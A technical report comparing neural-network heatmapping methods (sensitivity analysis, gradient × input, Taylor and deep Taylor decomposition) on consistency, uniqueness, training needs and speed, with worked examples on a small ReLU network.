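# Comparing heatmapping methods for neural networks: consistency, uniqueness, stability and speed

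## What a heatmap is and the properties used to compare methods

A heatmap is a set of scores that explains a single prediction of a neural network. Each input gets one score, usually called its relevance. If the network classifies photographs, the inputs are pixels, and the scores form an image of the same size in which bright areas mark the pixels that mattered for the prediction. Heatmaps can also be made for the words of a text or the readings in a time series.

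People make heatmaps mainly to check that a network bases its answers on the right features. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, warn that high accuracy can come from artefacts in the data, which is a serious problem in medicine or self-driving cars. There is no independent record of how much each pixel really contributed to a score, so researchers have often instead listed properties that a good heatmap should have and checked which methods satisfy them.

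*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) compares the properties of four heatmapping methods and summarizes the results in a small yes-or-no table.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is max(0, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b). A neuron is active when its output is above zero. Later layers take their inputs from earlier ones, and the last layer produces a score f(x), for instance the strength of the evidence that photograph x shows a cat.

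The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 2.5)

f = h₁ + h₂

At the input x = (2, 1), the first neuron gives h₁ = 2, the second gives h₂ = 0.5, and the output is f = 2.5. A heatmap for this prediction is a pair of numbers (R₁, R₂), and most of the methods discussed here are designed to split the 2.5 between x₁ and x₂.

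Many heatmapping methods start from the gradient, the list of derivatives of f with respect to each input variable. When both neurons are active, the two formulas add up to f = 3x₁ − 3.5, so the gradient is (3, 0) at every such input. A set of inputs with one constant gradient is called a linear region. This network has four, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. The output changes continuously from one region to the next, but the gradient jumps.

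It is harder to decide how much relevance the second input, x₂, should get. Raising x₂ increases h₁ and decreases h₂ by the same amount, so x₂ has no net effect on the output near this point. Setting x₂ to zero would leave f at exactly 2.5. This could justify giving x₂ no relevance, but h₁ supplies most of the output and depends on x₂ as strongly as on x₁, which is a reason to give x₂ a share. Sensitivity analysis looks only at the gradient and gives x₂ no relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition works neuron by neuron and gives it some.

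Both biases (−1 and −2.5) are negative. Montavon and colleagues require this of the one-layer networks they start from because it guarantees that f is zero when all inputs are zero. Taylor decomposition needs an input where the function is zero, called a root point, as its reference.

### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

The idea that relevances should add up to the output entered this literature chiefly through Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the pixels. The central requirement is that the total never changes on the way:

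f(x) = … = (sum of relevances in layer l + 1) = (sum of relevances in layer l) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which obeys Kirchhoff's law at every junction of a circuit and therefore in the circuit as a whole. Landecker and colleagues had already proposed a propagation rule with a conservation property in 2013, as Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version of their 2015 paper, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*.

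Montavon and colleagues turned the requirement into a definition that applies to any heatmap, whether or not a layer-by-layer method produced it. They assume that f is never negative and that f(x) = 0 means the object is absent. A method's heatmaps are then

- conservative if Σᵢ Rᵢ(x) = f(x) for every input x;
- positive if Rᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every input x and every i;
- consistent if they are both.

Conservation is useful because, if the scores add up to the output, they can be summed over any part of the image to give that part's share of the output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison of the relevance inside and outside the box around an object. The share outside the box was much larger for chairs and sofas than for aeroplanes and sheep, where most of the relevance lay inside.

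*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a closely related term, "complete", for scores that add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. When f(x′) is zero, "complete" and "conservative" mean the same thing, as in the small network above if the baseline is (0, 0).

A consistent heatmap is empty whenever the network detects nothing, that is, when f(x) = 0. Conservation requires the scores to sum to zero, and since none of them is negative, they must all be zero. For example, at the input (0.5, 0.2), both neurons of the small network are inactive, so the only consistent heatmap is (0, 0). Conservation alone would also allow (3, −3), which highlights an object that the network did not detect.

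Positivity is the more debatable half of the definition. As Montavon and colleagues state, it assumes that no input is evidence against the prediction. Bach and colleagues had earlier allowed f to take either sign and used negative relevance to mark evidence against the object. They gave a one-signed heatmap as their example of what can go wrong. If a linear function has two terms, 3 and −1, then f = 2 and the natural heatmap is (3, −1). Dividing the 2 in proportion to the terms' absolute sizes gives (1.5, 0.5) instead. The sum is still right, but the second input now appears to support a prediction that it lowers, which Bach and colleagues call unrealistic for many classification problems. The natural heatmap fails the definition of consistency published five months later, by a group that included several of the same people, although the misleading one satisfies it.

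Positivity is still a reasonable requirement if f measures the amount of an object in an image, with zero as the minimum, and the heatmap is meant to show which pixels make up that amount. But a positive heatmap leaves out negative effects. In the small network, x₂ enters h₂ with a negative weight, which a score at or above zero cannot express.

### Consistent heatmaps that explain nothing

Montavon and colleagues give two heatmaps that satisfy their own definition and are useless. The first spreads the output evenly over all d pixels:

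Rᵢ(x) = f(x)/d for every i.

The second puts everything on the first pixel:

R₁(x) = f(x), and Rᵢ(x) = 0 for every other i.

For the small network at (2, 1), these are (1.25, 1.25) and (2.5, 0). Both add up to 2.5 and neither has a negative score, but computing them requires nothing about the network except its output. On photographs, the first method would always return a uniform grey rectangle, a little brighter when the network is more confident, and the second would return a single bright dot in the corner.

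Failing the consistency test may therefore count against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favour. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues responded to this problem by no longer adding conditions. They hold that nobody can write down every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so the choice of a particular algorithm, derived from a mathematical model, has to supply the rest. This position is fair, but it makes the quality of the heatmap depend on whether the derivation is sound, which can't be checked using the definition. Samek and colleagues later named two of the missing criteria, the balance between positive and negative scores and the link between a pixel's score and its effect on the output.

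### Uniqueness, training and speed

The other three properties in the 2015 comparison concern the procedure that produces the heatmap. The paper doesn't formally define them, but its discussion of the methods makes their meaning fairly clear.

A method has a unique solution if the network and the input together determine the heatmap. Sensitivity analysis has one because it computes the heatmap directly from the gradient. A method that searches for a root point may not, because the search can end at different points depending on where it starts. A method can be unique in this sense whether or not some set of axioms would single it out from all other methods.

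A method is training-free if it needs no fitted parameters beyond those of the network. Montavon and colleagues wanted this property because a large network may take weeks or months to train, and they did not want users to have to train another model for each neuron before they could explain anything.

Fast computation means roughly one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Taylor decomposition of a whole network is slower because it repeatedly evaluates the function and its gradient while searching for a root. Montavon and colleagues found that it required too much computation for CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two image classifiers, so they left it out of their experiments on those networks.

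### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" names three different things in this literature, and a method can do well on one while failing another.

In the 2015 table, "sensitivity" refers to a method, sensitivity analysis, which scores each input by the squared derivative, Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)². The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues stresses that these scores explain a variation of the output and not its value. For a network that detects cars, they show "what makes this image more/less a car". Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear function f = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Splitting up its value gives wᵢxᵢ for each input, while sensitivity analysis gives wᵢ², which is the same whether or not the feature is present in the image.

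Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for two axioms. Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for a feature if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and the network's outputs for them differ. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. They illustrate the first axiom with the one-neuron function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Sensitivity analysis therefore gives x a score of zero, which violates Sensitivity(a). The same happens in the small network, where moving from the baseline (2, 2) to (2, 1) changes the output from 3 to 2.5, but the derivative with respect to x₂ at (2, 1) is zero.

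These axioms rule out some heatmaps that satisfy consistency. The evenly spread heatmap violates Sensitivity(b) if the network ignores any pixel, and the first-pixel heatmap violates Sensitivity(a) if changing some other pixel changes the output.

The third meaning concerns the heatmap's own response to small changes in the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of an explanation Φ at x as the largest change it undergoes within a distance r of x:

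max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

A low max-sensitivity is good, but "sensitivity" is also the name of an axiom that methods should satisfy and of a heatmapping method. This report uses "stability" to avoid the confusion. A heatmap is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable, with a max-sensitivity of zero, but uninformative.

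"Consistency" also has two meanings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it as an axiom for SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value from game theory. Under this axiom, if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its score must not be lower in the second. This report uses the unrelated 2015 definition from here on.

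### The 2015 verdicts

The four methods in the comparison are sensitivity analysis; Taylor decomposition, which expands the whole network around a root point; and two versions of deep Taylor decomposition, which repeats that step neuron by neuron. The two versions differ in the relevance model, the simple function that stands in for a neuron's relevance so that the method can pass it further down. The min-max relevance model has parameters of its own to train, while the training-free one reuses the network's weights. Montavon and colleagues judged the four as follows:

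| | Sensitivity analysis | Taylor decomposition | Deep Taylor, min-max | Deep Taylor, training-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | no | no | yes† | yes |
| Unique solution | yes | no‡ | no‡ | yes |
| Training-free | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fast computation | yes | no | yes | yes |

† Conservative except for a fitting error, the gap between the relevance model's output and the relevance it has to redistribute.

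‡ Finding a root and training a relevance model are both non-convex problems in general, so a search can stop at different solutions.

Whether Taylor decomposition has a unique solution depends on the network. An earlier table in the same paper, which covers only one-layer networks, marks the solution as unique. In a one-layer network of the kind used here, the inputs with zero output form a convex set, so exactly one of them is nearest to x. In deeper networks, the nearest point may not be unique.

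In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues split the first row in two and mark sensitivity analysis and Taylor decomposition as positive but not conservative. According to a further footnote, Taylor decomposition is positive only if one replaces max(0, ·) with a smooth approximation. Neither version has a row for stability. The 2015 paper calls its method stable, but in the sense that it works across different architectures and datasets.

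The training-free method is the only one in the table with a yes in every row. This is not enough to favor it, because a heatmap that spreads f(x) evenly over the pixels would also get all four yeses. Such a heatmap is consistent and unique, needs no training, and takes only one forward pass and a division to compute.

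## Sensitivity analysis and Taylor decomposition of the whole network

The simplest heatmapping methods ignore the layers of a network and treat it as one function f. All they need is the function's values and derivatives. They rest on the first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates f at the input x by starting from a reference point x̃ and assuming that f changes along a straight line from there:

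f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

The sum in the middle has one term for each input, so its terms can serve as a heatmap. The other two terms don't belong to any particular input. The zero-order term f(x̃) is the network's output at the reference point, and the remainder ε is the error of the linear approximation. The heatmap is conservative only if these two terms add up to zero.

Sensitivity analysis uses a reference point very close to x, which keeps the remainder at zero but leaves almost all of the output in the zero-order term. Taylor decomposition removes the zero-order term by using a point where f is zero, but that point is usually far enough from x to make the linear approximation inaccurate.

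### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis scores each input by the squared derivative of the output at x:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, computes all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass. Sensitivity analysis is older than deep learning's success with images. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues lists uses in medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and the prediction of whether chemicals cause mutations. Some people use the derivative's absolute value instead of its square, and others keep its sign. Higgs, Jones and colleagues use the signed derivative in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) and point out that it is the counterpart of what weather forecasters call adjoint sensitivity.

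In the small network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, 0), so the heatmap is (9, 0).

It isn't obvious that this has anything to do with splitting up the output of 2.5. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues nevertheless derived the formula as a special case of a Taylor expansion. They placed the reference point a tiny step away from x, in the direction in which f falls fastest:

x̃ = x − δ · ∇f(x)

Here ∇f is the gradient and δ is a small positive number. The difference xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is then δ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. If the step stays inside the linear region of x, the derivatives at x̃ are the same as at x and the remainder is zero, which gives

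f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ δ · (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Each term of the sum is a squared derivative times δ. Since δ is arbitrary, only the ratios between scores are meaningful, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge.

With δ = 0.01, the reference point in the small network is (1.97, 1), where the output is 2.41. The first-order terms are (0.09, 0), so they account for only 0.09 of the original output of 2.5. The other 2.41 is in the zero-order term, which the method discards. A longer step doesn't help much. Further downhill, h₂ switches off at (1.75, 1), where the output is still 1.75, so even the longest step within the linear region would distribute only 0.75.

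This is why the heatmap is positive but not conservative. Its scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is 9 here and has no fixed relation to the output. At (4, 1), for example, the output is 8.5, more than three times as high, but the heatmap is still (9, 0) because the point lies in the same linear region.

These scores correctly show which inputs to change to push the output up or down, although squaring hides the direction in which to change them. They explain very little about where the 2.5 came from.

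Squaring also exaggerates differences, so a pixel with a derivative ten times as large as its neighbour's gets a hundred times the score. This probably helps explain why Montavon and colleagues found that sensitivity analysis put most of the relevance on a few pixels in photographs.

### Gradient × input

An obvious improvement is to take into account how strongly a feature is present. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

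Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A feature now gets a high score only if it is present in the data and the network reacts to it. Simonyan and colleagues had used this product for image classifiers by 2013. Unlike a squared derivative, the product can be negative, for example when a feature has a positive value and lowers the output.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) contains the complaint that many papers multiply gradients by inputs or activations without giving a theoretical basis. For one class of networks there is a good one, which the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues sets out. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles the output of every neuron, and in general f(tx) = t · f(x) for any t ≥ 0. Neurons that are active at x therefore stay active all the way from x towards the origin, and the others stay inactive. Now take the reference point sx, where s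 is a positive number close to zero. Three things follow:

- The output there is s · f(x), which is almost zero.
- The gradient is the same as at x.
- The remainder is zero, because the whole path lies in one linear region.

The first-order terms are (1 − s) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which become gradient × input as s goes to zero. In a bias-free ReLU network, gradient × input is therefore a Taylor decomposition at a root, or arbitrarily close to one, and its heatmaps are conservative. It also gives the same scores as the simplest LRP rule.

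Biases spoil this. In the small network, gradient × input gives (2 · 3, 1 · 0) = (6, 0), which adds up to 6 when the output is only 2.5. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved an identity for ReLU networks that shows where the difference comes from:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The second sum runs over all the biases in the network. At (2, 1), both neurons are active, and the derivative of the output with respect to each bias is 1. The bias terms are therefore −1 and −2.5, and the two sums add up to 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. In a numerical check in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), the two sides of the identity were equal to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

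If we delete both biases from the small network, h₁ and h₂ both equal 3 at (2, 1) and the output is 6. So the heatmap (6, 0) is conservative for the network without biases rather than the original one.

Srinivas and Fleuret found that the bias terms are not small in practice. Many networks contain normalization layers, which subtract running averages and so act like hidden biases, and these were often much larger than the explicit ones. They keep the bias terms as additional scores that belong to neurons instead of inputs. The scores then add up to the network's output, but the result is no longer a heatmap with one score per input.

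They also proved that no such heatmap can fully solve the problem. They consider two properties:

- A map has weak dependence on the input if, within a linear region, it depends only on the weights and the constant of that region. Sensitivity analysis has this property.
- A map is complete, in a looser sense than the usual one, if the map and the input together are enough to work out the output.

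No method can have both properties for piecewise linear functions in general. Intuitively, a linear function of d inputs has d + 1 parameters (d weights and a constant), but a heatmap has only d scores. In the small network's top region, where f = 3x₁ − 3.5, a heatmap that shows the weights leaves out the −3.5. With biases, gradient × input has neither property, since its scores change with x inside a region and still don't reveal the constant.

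Multiplying by the input doesn't help where the function is flat either. The input of the one-neuron function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) still gets a score of zero at x = 2. Srinivas and Fleuret's method assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant term. This is arithmetically correct, because the max(0, ·) term is zero at that point, but the input's score still violates Sensitivity(a).

### What gradient × input is measured against

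Gradient × input has no explicit reference point, but it implicitly uses the origin. Sarpong and Commey describe it as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the origin. This is slightly inaccurate, because the method takes the gradient at x and extends the tangent there back to the origin. In the small network, the gradient at the origin is (0, 0), so an expansion there would give a blank heatmap. The tangent at (2, 1) is 3x₁ − 3.5, which equals −3.5 at the origin, although the network's real output there is 0. The method distributes the tangent's total rise of 6, from −3.5 at the origin to 2.5 at (2, 1).

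The meaning of the scores therefore depends on what an input of zero represents. In many images, zero is a black pixel, which is a reasonable way to represent "nothing there". In standardized data, zero is each feature's average, so a feature near its average gets almost no relevance, however sensitive the network's output is to it.

Higgs and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from the early study of chaos whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. The network was very accurate (R² = 0.9999). Near the centre of the butterfly, a tiny change in the variables x or y can determine which wing the system moves to next, and the gradients for these variables peak there. Gradient × input, however, gives them little relevance there because their values are close to zero.

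Higgs and colleagues then compared the scores across 500 states of the system. The signed scores of the gradient-based sensitivity methods barely correlated with those of the group that includes gradient × input and LRP (between −0.08 and 0.02). Ignoring signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. They conclude that the methods answer different questions and do not approximate one true explanation. The system has only three inputs, far fewer than an image classifier, but the formulas give no reason to expect agreement in larger networks either.

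Gradient × input remains popular, partly because it takes no more computation than sensitivity analysis. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes a framework that would allow an exact decomposition with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, but uses gradient × input for all its visualizations of the input because averaging takes more computation. Gradient × input is also of theoretical interest because, according to a theorem in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), any method that is complete, linear in the function and satisfies a sensitivity axiom equals gradient × input plus a remainder, if the function is smooth enough. The remainder is zero for linear functions. For other functions, the theorem is less informative when the remainder is large. In the small network, a heatmap that sums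 to 2.5 would need a total remainder of −3.5.

### Taylor decomposition at the nearest root

Taylor decomposition gets rid of the zero-order term by choosing a reference point where f(x̃) = 0. The scores are

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

In 2015, Montavon and colleagues illustrated the idea with a picture of a building. A good root point would be the same picture with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, and the derivatives show which parts of it the network responds to. Pixels that are the same in both pictures get a score of zero.

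A root can stand for an absent object, but Bach and colleagues allow negative outputs, so their root is a point where the output favours neither "cat" nor "no cat". The heatmap then explains why the network's output favours "cat" over "no cat".

A function usually has many roots, and the heatmap depends on which one we use. Both groups prefer a root close to x, since the straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. Montavon and colleagues write the search for the nearest root as an optimisation problem:

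minimise ‖ξ − x‖² over all ξ in the input domain with f(ξ) = 0

For the small network, we can find the nearest root by hand. The output is zero when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.5. The nearest point to (2, 1) that meets the first condition is (1, 0). It also meets the second, because 2 · 1 − 0 = 2, so it is the nearest root.

The function f has no derivative at (1, 0), because the neuron h₁ is exactly at the point where it switches on. If we use the gradient on the side facing x, where h₁ is active and h₂ is not, we get (1, 1). The difference x − x̃ is also (1, 1), so the heatmap is (1, 1). The second input now gets some relevance, but the scores add up to 2, not the output of 2.5.

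If we used the slope on the other side, the gradient would be (0, 0) and the heatmap would be blank. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues used the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of f(x) instead of an exact root. In the small network, that point is just beyond (1.125, 0.125) and gives a heatmap of about (0.875, 0.875). The heatmap accounts for 1.75 of the output of 2.5, and the zero-order term accounts for 0.25. The remaining 0.5 is missing for the same reason as before.

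### Why the scores are positive

If f is smooth and its gradient at the nearest root isn't zero, the line from x̃ to x must be perpendicular to the surface on which f = 0. Otherwise we could slide along the surface and get closer to x. The gradient is also perpendicular to this surface, so the two point along the same line:

x − x̃ = c · ∇f(x̃)

The constant c is positive, because f rises from zero as we leave the root in the direction of x. Inserting this into the formula for the scores gives

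Rᵢ = c · (∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃))²

No score can be negative. Like sensitivity analysis, Taylor decomposition uses squared derivatives, but it evaluates them at the root and multiplies them by a constant with a definite value. In the small network this constant, c, is 1, and squaring the gradient (1, 1) gives the heatmap (1, 1).

The argument has an awkward gap. Montavon and colleagues assume that f is never negative. A smooth function of this kind is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every score. Their smooth replacement for max(0, z) gets around this:

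(1/t) · log(0.5 + 0.5 · exp(tz))

The function approaches max(0, z) as t grows, but it dips slightly below zero when z is negative, so its slope is nonzero where it crosses zero. For the small network, the heatmap at (2, 1) approaches (0.75, 0.75) as t grows, whereas the one-sided slope gave (1, 1). Positivity holds in both cases, but the size of the scores depends on how we treat the corner in max(0, z).

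### Why the scores do not add up to the output

For a smooth function, the remainder consists of second-order and higher-order terms, most of which involve several inputs. For example, if we expand f = x₁x₂ at the origin, both first derivatives are zero and the entire output comes from the second-order term x₁x₂, which depends on both inputs. Montavon and colleagues leave such terms out because they are hard to divide among the inputs.

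A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, so its losses come from crossing into other regions. The straight path from (2, 1) to the root at (1, 0) in the small network shows this. Over the first half, both neurons contribute as the output falls from 2.5 to 1, and h₂ switches off at the midpoint, (1.5, 0.5). Over the second half, only h₁ is active and the output falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at the root is correct for the second half but doesn't include h₂, so the 0.5 that h₂ contributed at (2, 1) is missing from the heatmap.

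At (1.2, 0.4), only h₁ is active to begin with. The output is 0.6, the nearest root is (0.9, 0.1), and the heatmap is (0.3, 0.3), which sums exactly to the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes the general difficulty in similar terms. Some neurons respond to only a few data points and others to many, so a prediction is a sum of local and global effects, and it is hard or impossible to find one root whose gradient captures them all.

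In a one-layer network like this one, a Taylor heatmap can lose relevance but can't create any. Each neuron is a convex function of the inputs, so their sum f is convex too and never lies below any of its tangents. The tangent at the root therefore reaches at most f(x) when we extend it to x. This fits the 2015 experiments on handwritten digits, in which the method lost a large share of the output. Gradient × input has the opposite problem. It extends the tangent at x to the origin, where the tangent is zero or less, so its total is at least f(x). In the example, f(x) is 2.5, the Taylor heatmap totals 2, and gradient × input totals 6.

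Sixt and Landgraf (2022) are stricter in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They argue that a valid root must lie in the same linear region as x, because Taylor's theorem requires continuous derivatives between the two points. If the root lies elsewhere, the gradient can be completely different and nothing limits the size of the error. The small network has no valid root for (2, 1), because both neurons are active throughout that point's region and the output is therefore above zero everywhere in it. By this standard, the heatmap (1, 1) doesn't count as even an approximate Taylor expansion, because the theorem doesn't apply. I would not go quite that far for one-layer networks, where convexity at least fixes the sign of the error, but deeper networks lack this guarantee.

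### One nearest root or several

The nearest root is unique in one-layer networks but not always in deeper ones, because of the shape of the set of roots.

The output of a one-layer network is zero exactly when the weighted sum inside every neuron is zero or less. Each of these conditions restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that meet all of them form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Such a set has only one point nearest to x. If there were two, the point halfway between them would also be in the set, and it would be closer to x than either. Limiting each pixel to a range of allowed values doesn't change this, since the allowed images also form a convex set.

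A second layer can destroy the convexity. Consider this network, which has no biases:

u = max(0, x₁)

v = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f = max(0, u − v)

When both inputs are positive, the output is the smaller of the two. The network works like a logical "and", because it detects something only if both features are present. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and the two nearest roots, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are both at a distance of 1. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has an output of 0.5, so it is not a root.

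The two roots give opposite heatmaps. With (0, 1) as the reference point, the heatmap is (1, 0), and all the relevance goes to the first input. With (1, 0), it is (0, 1). Both are consistent, so the 2015 definition gives no reason to prefer either. Bach and colleagues suggest averaging over all the nearest roots, which would give (0.5, 0.5) here. That seems the most sensible answer for an "and", but it requires finding every nearest root, and even one is hard to find in a large network.

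Exact ties like this are rare. At (1, 0.9), the single nearest root is (1, 0). But (0, 0.9) is closer to x than any other root in its neighbourhood, so a search that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck there and return the wrong heatmap. The minus sign in front of v causes this problem. If all the weights after the first layer were zero or positive, the network would still be convex, but trained networks normally have weights of both signs.

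### Searching for roots in large networks

Taylor decomposition can work well when the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues apply it to a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with low predicted strength, the heatmap attributes the prediction to low cement content and below-average age, partly offset by a large amount of blast furnace slag. An engineer could check this explanation against what is known about concrete.

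Images are much harder. There is no general formula for the nearest root, so the slow search is necessary. A faster computer would solve that problem, but it wouldn't make the root meaningful. Finding the nearest root means finding the smallest change to the image that makes the network stop detecting the object. This is close to an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for people to notice that drastically alters a network's output. Montavon and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, for the nearest-root problem, and Sixt and Landgraf cite the same paper for adversarial perturbations.

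Samek and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the number of pixels. If a barely visible change to each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image lowers the score by 0.0001, changing all of them lowers it by about 5, which may be enough to reach zero. The search then returns the same photograph with faint noise, instead of one without the building. The difference x − x̃ is that noise, and the heatmap shows where it lowered the score most. The heatmap's scores can still be positive and may add up to roughly the right total, so a consistency check would not reveal the problem.

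The gradients themselves are also unreliable in deep networks. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to the image classifier VGG-16. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster between frames than the score did. Researchers call this effect "shattered gradients". *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) links it to the number of kinks in a ReLU network, which grows exponentially with depth, so that gradients at neighbouring points can be very different. The problem persists in newer architectures. *DAVE* (2026) studies vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and traces their unstable gradient maps to internal operations that change with the input.

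One remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. The resulting heatmap is less noisy, but it describes a slightly different function and requires one backward pass per copy.

Good predictions don't guarantee good gradients either. Because the equations of the Lorenz-63 system are known, Higgs and colleagues could compare their network's derivatives with the true ones. The two could differ most where the network's forecasts were best. The network was trained to match values, and a function can closely match another in value while its slope is wrong almost everywhere.

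According to Sixt and Landgraf, the more general problem behind these difficulties is that the linear regions are small. In the worst case, their number grows exponentially with depth, so a first-order expansion is exact only in a tiny neighbourhood around x, which is unlikely to contain a root of the whole network. Montavon and colleagues expected the expansion to be easier one neuron at a time, because a single ReLU neuron has only two linear regions and a short formula gives its nearest root.

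## Deep Taylor decomposition of a single layer

Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time, starting at the output and working backwards to the inputs. Montavon and colleagues first derive it for a network with one hidden layer, where every step has an exact solution. They call this a detection-pooling network, because the hidden neurons detect features and the output pools them by adding up their activations:

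hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

f = Σⱼ hⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and every bias bⱼ is zero or negative. The small network with f = h₁ + h₂ has this form, so we can use it to work through the derivation with numbers.

### From the output to the hidden neurons

The first step splits the output among the hidden neurons. This needs a root point, which here means a set of activations that add up to zero. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so the only possible root is the one where all the activations are zero. The derivative of f with respect to each activation is 1, and the Taylor term for neuron j is therefore 1 · (hⱼ − 0). This gives the first propagation rule:

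Rⱼ = hⱼ

Each hidden neuron receives relevance equal to its activation. At (2, 1), h₁ gets 2 and h₂ gets 0.5. The relevances add up to exactly f, because f is the sum of the activations and its Taylor expansion has no remainder.

### From a hidden neuron to the inputs

The second step splits each neuron's relevance among the inputs. Each neuron gets its own root point, which is the main difference from Taylor decomposition of the whole network. In the small network, the nearest root of f was (1, 0), and h₂ switched off on the way there, so its 0.5 was missing from the heatmap. If each neuron has its own root, we can place that root exactly where the neuron switches off.

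An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. For an active one, we choose a direction v and move away from x against it until the weighted sum inside the neuron reaches zero:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − t · vᵢ, with t chosen so that Σᵢ x̃ᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ = 0

For an active neuron, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ is simply Rⱼ. Solving for the step length gives t = Rⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ, where k runs over all the inputs. The derivative of the neuron with respect to input i is wᵢⱼ, taken on the active side of the boundary. Multiplying it by the distance moved, t · vᵢ, and adding up over all the hidden neurons gives the general rule:

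Rᵢ = Σⱼ [vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ] · Rⱼ

The fraction in brackets is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i. For each neuron, these shares add up to 1 whatever v is, so relevance is conserved. The only exception is a direction parallel to the boundary, which never reaches it.

Positivity does depend on v. No share is negative if each vᵢ is zero or has the same sign as wᵢⱼ. In other words, moving to the root must not change any input in a way that raises the neuron's activation.

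Almost any direction leads to some root, and Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory gives no principled way to choose one. Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring the root to be a valid input. In an image, for example, no pixel of the root should be darker than black.

### Four directions and the rules they produce

**The w²-rule.** If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root is always available. The shortest way to the boundary is along the neuron's own weights, so vᵢ = wᵢⱼ:

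Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ²] · Rⱼ

For h₁, this gives the root (1, 0) and the shares (1, 1), the same heatmap that Taylor decomposition of the whole network produced. For h₂, it gives the root (1.8, 1.1) and the shares (0.4, 0.1). The shares add up to (1.4, 1.1), which includes the 0.5 missing from the whole-network heatmap.

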